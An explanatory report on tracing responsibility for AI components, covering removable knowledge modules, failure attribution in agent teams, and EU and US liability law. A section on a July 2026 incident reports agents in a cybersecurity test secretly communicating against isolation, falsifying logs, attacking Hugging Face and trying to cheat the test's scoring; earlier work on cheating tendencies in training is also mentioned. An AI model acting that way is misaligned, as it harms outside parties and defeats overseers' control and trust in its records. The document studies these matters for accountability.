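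In language models, this separation can extend to texts that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream in several layers. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not confined learning about those tokens. They call this absorption. Once a region of the network contains useful features for a subject, the model uses them on related texts, so the other weights have less error to correct and learn less about the subject.

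Absorption is useful because labels for harmful knowledge are always incomplete. If developers filter out the virology texts they can identify, the model still learns from those they missed. With gradient routing, much of that learning can end up in the removable region anyway.

With the original method, deleting a module also harmed the model's performance on other text. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined 20 virology-related tokens to part of the first eight layers and then deleted that part. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they briefly retrained the model on web text and tried to restore the biology with two examples, the error was still 0.18 higher than before on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The results also depended heavily on which tokens and regions they chose.

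Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a more precise version called selective gradient masking. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Training followed three rules:

- Texts labelled as Spanish change only the reserved parts.
- Texts labelled as English run with the reserved parts switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
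- Unlabelled texts use and change everything.

The researchers then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With the reserved parts deleted, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. If the developers had relied on filtering, the unlabelled texts would have had their full effect, and leakage would have been 1. In the largest model tested for leakage (64 million parameters), leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which suggests that the method might work better in larger ones, although 64 million parameters is still tiny.

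Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 5–6% more computation than a normally trained one to reach the same performance on general topics. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, as many as a model needed if it had never seen the articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Restoring that knowledge took only 13 million tokens when it had instead been suppressed by a method applied after training. None of these methods stops someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

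### One removable module per subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward network. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. When the model trains on a virology text, the main network and the virology module both run, and the module always learns from the text.

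The main network also learned from about half of the batches of restricted texts. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but more of that ability remains when the module is off.

In Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, turning four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. With filtering, each version would need a separate run. Switching on several modules together did not make any of them noticeably worse, although Roland and colleagues had never trained the model with all of them on.

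Each version's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. In a test on children's stories, the topics that were kept scored 0.95 on average with GRAM, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. Stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. A removed topic can score this high because a model learns most of what it needs to predict such stories, including grammar and common words, from other stories. Removing a topic therefore takes away the benefit of training on it, but the model may still be able to write about it.

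GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when only half of the training data had labels. In the experiment with virology and the other restricted subjects, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Absorption probably explains the difference, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. The models needed the same training computation as ordinary models and had at most 10% more active parameters in their feed-forward networks. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks. They also warn that some restricted knowledge may overlap too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate the two. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not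 used GRAM in any of its production models.

Gradient routing can also confine behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it to train models of up to 32 billion parameters so that a tendency to cheat on tasks collected in removable weights.

### The designs and the five tests

| Design | Coherence | Exclusivity | Stability | Separability | Answerable party |
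|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Béna and Goodman's modules | Only with very few connections | Only with very few connections | No, roles can change within one input | Only with very few connections | Same makers for both |
| EMO's groups of experts | Yes, by subject | Not shown | Across documents, but untested across versions | Groups work alone, but repair is only partly successful | Same developer for all |
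| FlexOlmo's experts | Yes, by dataset | Partial | Weights are fixed, but use can change | Yes, for removal | Yes, each data owner |
| Selective gradient masking and GRAM | Yes, by subject | Partial | Unknown after further training | Yes, for removal | Same developer for all |

People assigned a job to each of FlexOlmo's experts and GRAM's modules before training, which they don't do for ordinary heads and experts. If the virology module does badly on virology questions, engineers can say that it fails to do what they built it for. But virology covers many facts and skills, so a poor score shows that something is wrong with the module without identifying the problem.

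Exclusivity is the main obstacle to assigning fault, because GRAM's main network always runs and a virology answer depends on it as well as on the module. Suppose the model gives a dose that is ten times too high. The module might have supplied a wrong fact, or the main network might have made an arithmetic mistake. Switching off the module would probably change the answer in both cases, so an engineer can't use this test to find out which happened. The test is much better for finding out whether the model could have given the answer without its training on virology.

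Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, for example to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would preserve the separation between modules or erode it. In FlexOlmo, an expert's weights stay the same when another owner joins, but each token can then be routed to one more expert. The original expert may therefore process different text than before, even though its owner has changed nothing.

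Of these designs, only FlexOlmo can have a different party responsible for each part. Each expert's owner chooses the data and trains the expert, so a fault in the data or the expert can be traced to that owner, though liability law would determine what the owner owes. But the owner doesn't control when the expert runs, because that depends on the scores of the other owners' experts and on the developers who combined them.

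## Failures in teams of AI agents

Developers can also divide work among several AI agents. An agent is a model that runs with its own instructions, memory and tools, such as a web browser. A team might have one agent to plan, another to search the web and a third to write code. Agents look more like units of responsibility than attention heads or experts do. A person or another model writes each agent's role in ordinary language, the system logs the messages, and an engineer can replace one agent without retraining the others.

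However, a written role is only an instruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do that job or that no other agent will do it too. An agent told to check code may rewrite it instead, or approve it without running it. The role does provide a standard for judging how well the agent did its job, which attention heads lack.

Several agents may also run on the same weights. The planner and the checker are then one network that receives different instructions and text. If the network tends to misread tables, every agent in the team has that weakness, and a new coder built on the same network will have it too. The checker may overlook the same mistakes that the coder tends to make. Changing an agent's instructions may still help, but nobody can trace a flaw in the shared weights to one member of the team.

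### The Who&When study

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. The tasks were real-world questions that take several steps to answer. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a single question, by choosing names, instructions and tools for up to four agents. These agents all ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The other 58 logs, some about 130 steps long, came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

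The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the decisive mistakes are

C = {(i, t) : Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected) = 0}

If C contains several mistakes, the rule blames the one with the smallest t, the earliest.

In the corrected run, everything before step t stays the same and the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Suppose one agent makes a harmless mistake at step 2 and another makes a fatal one at step 6. Correcting step 2 and every later step also removes the fatal mistake, so the formula, read literally, attributes the failure to step 2.

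The three experts who shared the work of labelling the logs followed a different rule. Under their guide, they had to name one agent for each log, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. If several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. The labels may therefore differ from the formula's result when a small mistake comes before a serious one.

Labelling took 84 hours in total, a little under half an hour per log. Each expert was uncertain about 15–30% of their own labels. The three discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. This gave every log a single label, but the label doesn't show how much the experts disagreed at first.

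Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o find the culprits in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake (binary search). The averages below give equal weight to the generated teams and Magentic-One.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
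| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods scored best at identifying the responsible agent and the responsible step. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it then had trouble picking out one step. Even the best method for identifying steps was barely better than guessing.

The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. When the researchers counted how often each Magentic-One agent was blamed, the web-browsing agent came first under all three methods, as it did in the human labels. A developer could use such a count to choose which agent to improve, but it wouldn't establish which agent caused any particular failure.

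### Results from 2026

Scores on the same 184 logs are now much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. In this method, a language model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive step.

In one log, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent at step 16 left it out. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the human label. This case is unusually clear because the browsing agent had supplied the right information and the last step only repeated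 the result.

Much of DeFA's success seems to come from tracing the error's path. When Deng and colleagues gave the model the same candidate steps without the links between them, its accuracy on steps fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

Newer models account for another part of the progress. Binary search with GPT-4o found the right step in about 16% of the logs, counting every log equally. With three models from 2026, the same method found it in 31.5–37.5%.

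Long logs remain difficult for DeFA, which identified the right step only 17.2% of the time in logs of 33 to 130 steps. Across logs of all lengths, it came within three steps of the labeled step 71.7% of the time, which would often be close enough for an engineer who planned to read that part of the log anyway.

Scores are much higher on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, where DeFA reached 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step in a sample of 300 text logs. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, so the makers did not have to judge past failures.

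Inserted errors can be conspicuous, though. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier found the inserted error in 95–100% of runs from two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record their reasoning. The classifier read one step at a time, so it could not trace anything between steps. High scores on this dataset may therefore partly reflect an ability to spot text that looks out of place. The dataset also leaves out tasks that would have failed without an inserted error because several agents each made a mistake.

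A diagnosis can help engineers even if it is often wrong about the exact step. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that turns logs of past runs into written advice for later ones. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6–15 percentage points higher than with the system's original method of diagnosis, rising from 63% to 78% in the best case. The advice had to prevent similar mistakes, and it could do that without naming the step that the experts would have blamed.

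### Failures with more than one culprit

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the team should have approached the task. An analyst who expects the team to search the web first will mark the step where it starts writing code, while another may see nothing wrong with it.

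This makes DeFA's 52.7% look better, because a tool that agreed with one competent expert could still score badly against another's label. The researchers attribute the poor results on Who&When to the fact that it requires a single answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' different judgements. This is only partly convincing, since sampling more answers also raises the chance of matching one of several labels. But their suggestion to rank steps by the share of experts who marked them is sensible, because it lets an engineer start with the mistakes that everyone recognized.

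Failures can also be classified without naming a culprit. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into 14 types. About a third of the failures came from poor coordination, such as an agent not asking for missing information or ignoring what another agent had told it. A larger share came from system design, and the rest came from poor checking of results.

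Coordination failures are especially hard to assign to one agent. If one agent leaves out information and the other doesn't ask for it, the failure is in the exchange between them. Responsibility for design failures lies outside the team, with whoever wrote the roles and decided what each agent would see.

### A planner, a coder and a checker

Suppose a shop owner asks a team of three agents for March sales after refunds. Sales were €10,000 and refunds were €800, so the right answer is €9,200. The planner tells the coder to "total the March sales". The coder guesses that refunds don't matter and writes a program that outputs €10,000. The checker, told to confirm that the program runs, approves it, and the system sends the owner the wrong figure.

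A different action by any one of the three would have saved the task. An engineer estimates how long it would take to prevent the same mistake in future:

| Agent | What it did | What would have saved the task | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Left out the refunds | Passing on the full request | 6 hours |
| Coder | Guessed | Asking whether to subtract refunds | 4 hours |
| Checker | Approved the program | Comparing the result with the request | 1 hour |

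If we blame the agent that made the earliest error, we choose the planner, because the vague order came first. If we blame the agent that would be quickest to fix, we choose the checker, because giving it the owner's request takes only an hour. Under the labelling guide for Who&When, experts pick the most serious mistake, and an expert could reasonably choose the coder, whose program produced the wrong number.

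*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses another rule, for agents that change records in a database. It attributes a failure to the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In the shop's case, the team could still have recovered from the vague order and the faulty program. If we assume it could not recover once the figure was sent, this rule attributes the failure to the checker's approval. Most of the failures in that study involved no such change, because the agent had not done something it needed to do, and the label went to the point where it gave up.

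Measures that divide credit treat the three agents alike. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the failure depended on each of them, and a Shapley value of 1/3. Even with a complete log of what the agents wrote, someone has to choose a rule to single out one agent.

Under the cheapest-repair rule, blame can also shift while the log stays the same. If the checker is another firm's product and the engineer can't alter it, the cheapest repair is to have the coder ask questions, so the blame moves to the coder. This is a reasonable way to plan repairs but an odd way to judge what happened. In the original case, the rule also puts the blame on an agent that followed its instructions exactly. The person who wrote those instructions and didn't give the checker the owner's request seems a better candidate.

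### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

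Nobody had designed this team, and its members had no assigned roles, though some agents began to hand out work to others. The logs were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. METR found only small-scale tests of this kind but could not rule out more. A log is therefore weaker evidence when the agents it records can alter it.

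Someone applying an earliest-error rule might blame the agent that set up the message board where most of the planning took place. But other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so the rest could probably have communicated without that agent. Another candidate is the agent that did the most to organize the early work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but its share had fallen to about 5% by the day of the main attack, when other coordinators were more active. Its role was important, but other agents could take it over, as backup heads can for an attention head.

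The agents also behaved very similarly. METR counted 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. The explanation probably lies in what the agents shared. Most had the same weights. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also shared a test environment that let them find one another, and many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which the test's designers had not intended.

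Tracing individual agents' actions was still worthwhile because it showed how the plan spread, when it turned towards Hugging Face, and which early messages a monitor might have caught. But blaming those agents would add little. Deleting the coordinator would leave hundreds of other agents using the same weights. To prevent another attack, an engineer would have to change the model, the test or the monitoring.

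On November 16, 2026, California sued the organizations behind the agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants the state has not yet named. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. None of these claims requires the state to show which agent did what, or that any part of a model failed to perform its function.

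The remedies also target the organizations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's reply doesn't blame its agents either. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesperson said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

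### Linking agents to legal persons

Once investigators had traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was clear whose they were. In other cases, a victim may have a complete record of what an agent did but not know whom to sue. Several proposals would therefore link each agent to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organization that can own property and appear in court.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, divide the problem into two links, one between an action and an agent, and one between the agent and a legal person. They argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful, but that none gives an injured party someone to hold liable.

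Their paper describes a national scheme in China, and its authors include staff of government bodies that are building it. They planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. It works as follows:

1. A person or organization proves its identity once, then registers each agent separately.
2. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the owner is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center knows which agents belong to the same coded reference but not whose reference it is.
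3. When an agent uses a service that requires accountability, it signs each request with its own key.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can identify the owner by ordering both agencies to hand over their information.

The businesses that deal with the agent never learn who owns it. This protects owners from platforms more than from the state, since a government that can compel both agencies can identify them. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the registered owner may be a front for the person responsible.

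*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public registry that would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Each system would also carry legal terms that computers can check as it acts, and its owner's permission could be withdrawn. The paper describes a "legal attribution gap" in current technology. Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to do something, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to give permission. The gap also affects benefits, such as ownership of the data an agent produces.

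Both schemes work best for agents that cooperate. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but an agent that breaks in through a security flaw doesn't have to show a registration. Registration alone also would not have let OpenAI see what its agents were doing. According to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

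A registry also can't divide the blame within a team. In the Chinese scheme, agents that share a parent agent's connection to the system inherit its link to the owner, so a trace leads to the same owner whichever agent acted. This is enough for the shop owner if one firm runs the planner, the coder and the checker, because that firm can answer for the wrong figure without anyone deciding which agent was at fault. If three firms supply the agents, the registry identifies all three but doesn't determine which firm has to pay the shop owner.

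## Who answers for a component in liability law

If three firms supply the planner, the coder and the checker, deciding which of them pays is a familiar legal problem, because manufacturers have long built products from other firms' parts. In liability law, a brake pad is a component because someone supplied it for a car, whereas interpretability researchers call an attention head a component because the network's designers specified it.

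### What counts as a component in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly covers software. The adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), begins with recitals, paragraphs that help courts interpret the law. According to the recitals, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

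The new rules apply to products that enter the EU market, or go into use there, after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 settled that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but an older AI system would probably come under the new rules if an update changed it substantially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

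The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the shop owner with the wrong sales figure would have to rely on a contract or other national law.

A component is "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. Raw materials count, and so do digital services that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Apart from these services, the definition does not depend on what the item does. Read literally, it might include an attention head, but that would not change who is liable, because the firm that trained the head also made the model and is already liable for the model. The category matters when different firms made the part and the product.

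The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and became part of it within the product manufacturer's control. The product's manufacturer is liable as well. Control includes consenting to another firm's component, but merely making a connection possible or recommending a brand isn't consent. The recitals give the example of a television whose maker advertises it as including a video app. The television's maker and the app's maker are both liable for defects in the app, even if the buyer has to download it from another firm's website.

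A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test applies to the whole product, so a product can be defective even if every part performed its function. The skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time, as its developers expected, could still be defective if patients were entitled to expect something safer. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

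### How the makers share the cost

Suppose a defective component causes an injury that costs €90,000, and the makers of the component and the finished product are both liable. The European Union's directive lets the injured person recover the full €90,000 from either one. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The injured person doesn't have to work out how responsibility divides between the two firms, but it still has to be divided, and the directive has no formula for doing so.

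A contract between the firms can't reduce what the injured person receives, but the manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a small software company that supplies a component.

Two of the defences depend on where the defect came from. The maker of a component is not liable if the product's defect is due to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, becomes liable as its manufacturer unless it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect.

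The defence for modified products is hard to apply to neural networks. A garage that replaces a car's engine can show that it left the brakes alone. A company that retrains another firm's model usually adjusts weights throughout the network, so it may have no unaffected part to point to. It could show that the original model gave the same wrong answer, but a court would have to decide whether that was enough. A company that added an expert to a model and left the other weights unchanged would have a better chance of using the defence.

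### Proving a defect without explaining the model

An injured person normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
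- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it remains too difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The European Union's recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, along with causal links that would require explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to explain which features of the system make the link hard to prove. The defendant can dispute that proof is too difficult and can rebut the presumption.

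This greatly reduces the need for interpretability in court, at least for a claim against the product's manufacturer. It may help less against the maker of a component, because that claim also requires that the component made the product defective. The article on presumptions covers a product's defect and the link from that defect to the damage, but not this requirement. National courts will also have to decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely", and they may disagree.

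### Duties between suppliers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm, and its strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A provider that buys in a model may need information from the firm that trained it to meet those rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, therefore requires the two firms to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The duty also covers suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but not those who publish such items under a free and open-source licence. General-purpose AI models don't get this exemption.

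A firm takes over as provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. The original provider must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

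These roles may still be too simple. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act. For instance, an organization that contributes an expert to a shared model supplies both training and part of the finished network.

The Act's definition of a safety component does depend on function. An AI system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. A system that detects a person in a lift's doorway could qualify because its provider built it to prevent injuries, and nobody would have to find the neurons that detect people. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a lift manufacturer that sells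 the system with the lift under its own name counts as the system's provider.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't specify who must compensate an injured person. But once its safety requirements apply, a court could presume under the Product Liability Directive that a product that violates them is defective.

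### Google's alleged role in Character.AI

American courts deal with suppliers through the component-parts doctrine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida's version, under which the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

- The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
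- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier can therefore be liable for a sound component if it helped to build it into an unsafe product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had used the Character.AI app heavily for months. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. The founders had previously developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim.

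Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in the app. The court agreed that Google would not be a supplier just because the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. It cited an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs had copied other drug companies' labels, which did not make those companies suppliers of a component. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.

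The court also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in the integration. Google had supplied specialized chips through its cloud service, and the complaint alleged that the app could not have existed as a product without them. The court contrasted this with a case about car seats, whose maker had designed them with the carmaker. That was not substantial participation, since most components are designed to work in a finished product.

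The comparison is debatable because the seat maker had worked with the carmaker on the seats, while an app may need a supplier's chips even if the supplier has no say in the app's design. Garcia's lawyer told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. The ruling is narrower. The court treated the infrastructure as evidence that Google had helped to integrate its models, not as the component itself.

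Garcia's complaint alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect and had led her son to attach too much meaning to its words. That manner was a behavior of the whole model, and Garcia did not have to identify the layers or heads that produced it. California likewise doesn't have to identify a faulty part in its suit against OpenAI.

The court let the component claim proceed without finding that Google had supplied a component, that the app was defective or that the app had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that the court dismissed one of the other claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

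The plaintiff separately claimed that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, and the court relied on allegations that Google employees had researched the dangers of its models. A component maker's strict liability doesn't depend on such knowledge.

### A hospital's expert and a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital in the EU trains a medical expert module on its records and supplies it to a developer. The developer combines it with other owners' experts in one model, as in FlexOlmo, and sells a health app that runs on the model. A patient asks how much of a liquid medicine to take. The right dose is 5 ml, but the app answers 50 ml. The patient takes that amount and is badly hurt.

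The patient can claim against the developer as the app's manufacturer. The developer might argue that a dose is only information, and the directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The patient could reply that the complaint is about the software that produced the dose, and the recitals state that software can cause damage when it runs. The patient's reply seems stronger, though no court has yet applied the new rules to such a case. If it succeeds, the patient still has to show that the app was not as safe as the public is entitled to expect, which shouldn't be difficult when the dose was ten times too high.

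A warning to check every dose would not make an otherwise defective app safe. If a nurse also missed the mistake, the developer's liability to the patient would stay the same. A court could reduce the compensation if the patient had been careless.

The hospital's expert is a component because it is an intangible item that the developer built into the app. The hospital's liability depends on whether it supplied the expert in the course of a commercial activity, which is possible even if the hospital is publicly funded or charged nothing. If it had released the expert as free and open-source software outside any such activity, only the developer would be liable for defects in it. The hospital's liability could therefore change with the terms of supply, even if the weights and the wrong dose stayed the same.

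Assuming that the app was defective and the expert was supplied commercially, the result would probably depend on the cause as follows:

| Cause of the wrong dose | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's records confused two units, and the expert learned the mistake | Liable | Liable |
| The shared public part of the model made an arithmetic mistake | Liable | Not liable |
| The router barely used the hospital's expert, and another expert supplied the dose | Liable | Not liable |
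| The developer told the hospital to remove units from the training data | Liable | Has a defence |
| Two experts, each accurate alone, gave a wrong dose when combined | Liable | Probably has a defence |

The developer is liable whatever happened inside the model, so the patient can recover full damages from the developer without knowing which expert ran. The cause matters if the patient sues the hospital, or if the developer wants the hospital to contribute to the damages.

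To get a contribution, the developer would need evidence that the hospital's expert was defective. Switching the expert off would be a poor test, as it was for GRAM's virology module. It would be better to run the public model alone and then with only the hospital's expert added. If the answer went from 5 ml to 50 ml, that would suggest the hospital's expert was at fault, though the fault could still lie in how the two worked together. The strongest evidence might be mixed-up units in the hospital's records, which an investigator could find without looking inside the model.

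The hospital and developer could also agree in advance on how to divide such costs. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, expect companies that develop and deploy the same AI system to settle these questions mostly by contract. An equal split would be much cheaper than arguing over the router, though it might be unfair in a particular case. If the app counted as high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital and developer would also need a written agreement about information and access. The hospital might have to disclose, for example, that its records contained few children.

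Under the Florida doctrine, the hospital would be liable if its expert was defective and caused the injury. If the expert was sound, the patient would have to show that the hospital substantially participated in integrating it. The hospital trained the expert to work alongside the public model, but the car seat case suggests that making a part to fit is not enough. If the hospital only published dosing guidelines that the developer used for training, the reasoning in Garcia suggests that it would not have supplied a component.

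### Decisions, control and explanations

The hospital case leaves open how the developer and the hospital should divide the cost. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that responsibility should follow the human decisions that shaped an AI system. He arranges them in five "layers", which are stages of building and using a system and have nothing to do with the layers of a transformer:

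| Hilbert's layer | Decision | People who make it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system should optimize for | Investors and developers |
| 1 | How to train it, and on what data | Developers |
| 2 | Where to offer it, to whom and with what safeguards | Providers and deployers |
| 3 | What to ask it | Users |
| 4 | Whether to monitor it and correct its mistakes | Users and operators |

At each stage, a court would ask whether a decision was attributable to that party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility the party should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. A developer chooses the process that makes some answers more likely than others, but not each answer, much as a die's manufacturer chooses the sides but not the result of a throw.

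This scheme is a good reply to the argument that nobody is responsible for an answer because nobody chose its words, but it is less useful for dividing responsibility. It doesn't separate the hospital's choice of records from the developer's choice of how to combine the experts, because both belong to layer 1. Hilbert wants shares to reflect how much each party's intentions shaped the output, but he offers no way to measure this and accepts that the stages affect one another. The EU's directive avoids the problem by not requiring proof of intention.

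He also overstates one of his legal examples. He writes that the court in *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable for using AI to screen job applicants. According to Blycha and colleagues, the 2024 ruling only allowed a claim that the tool's supplier had acted as the employer's agent.

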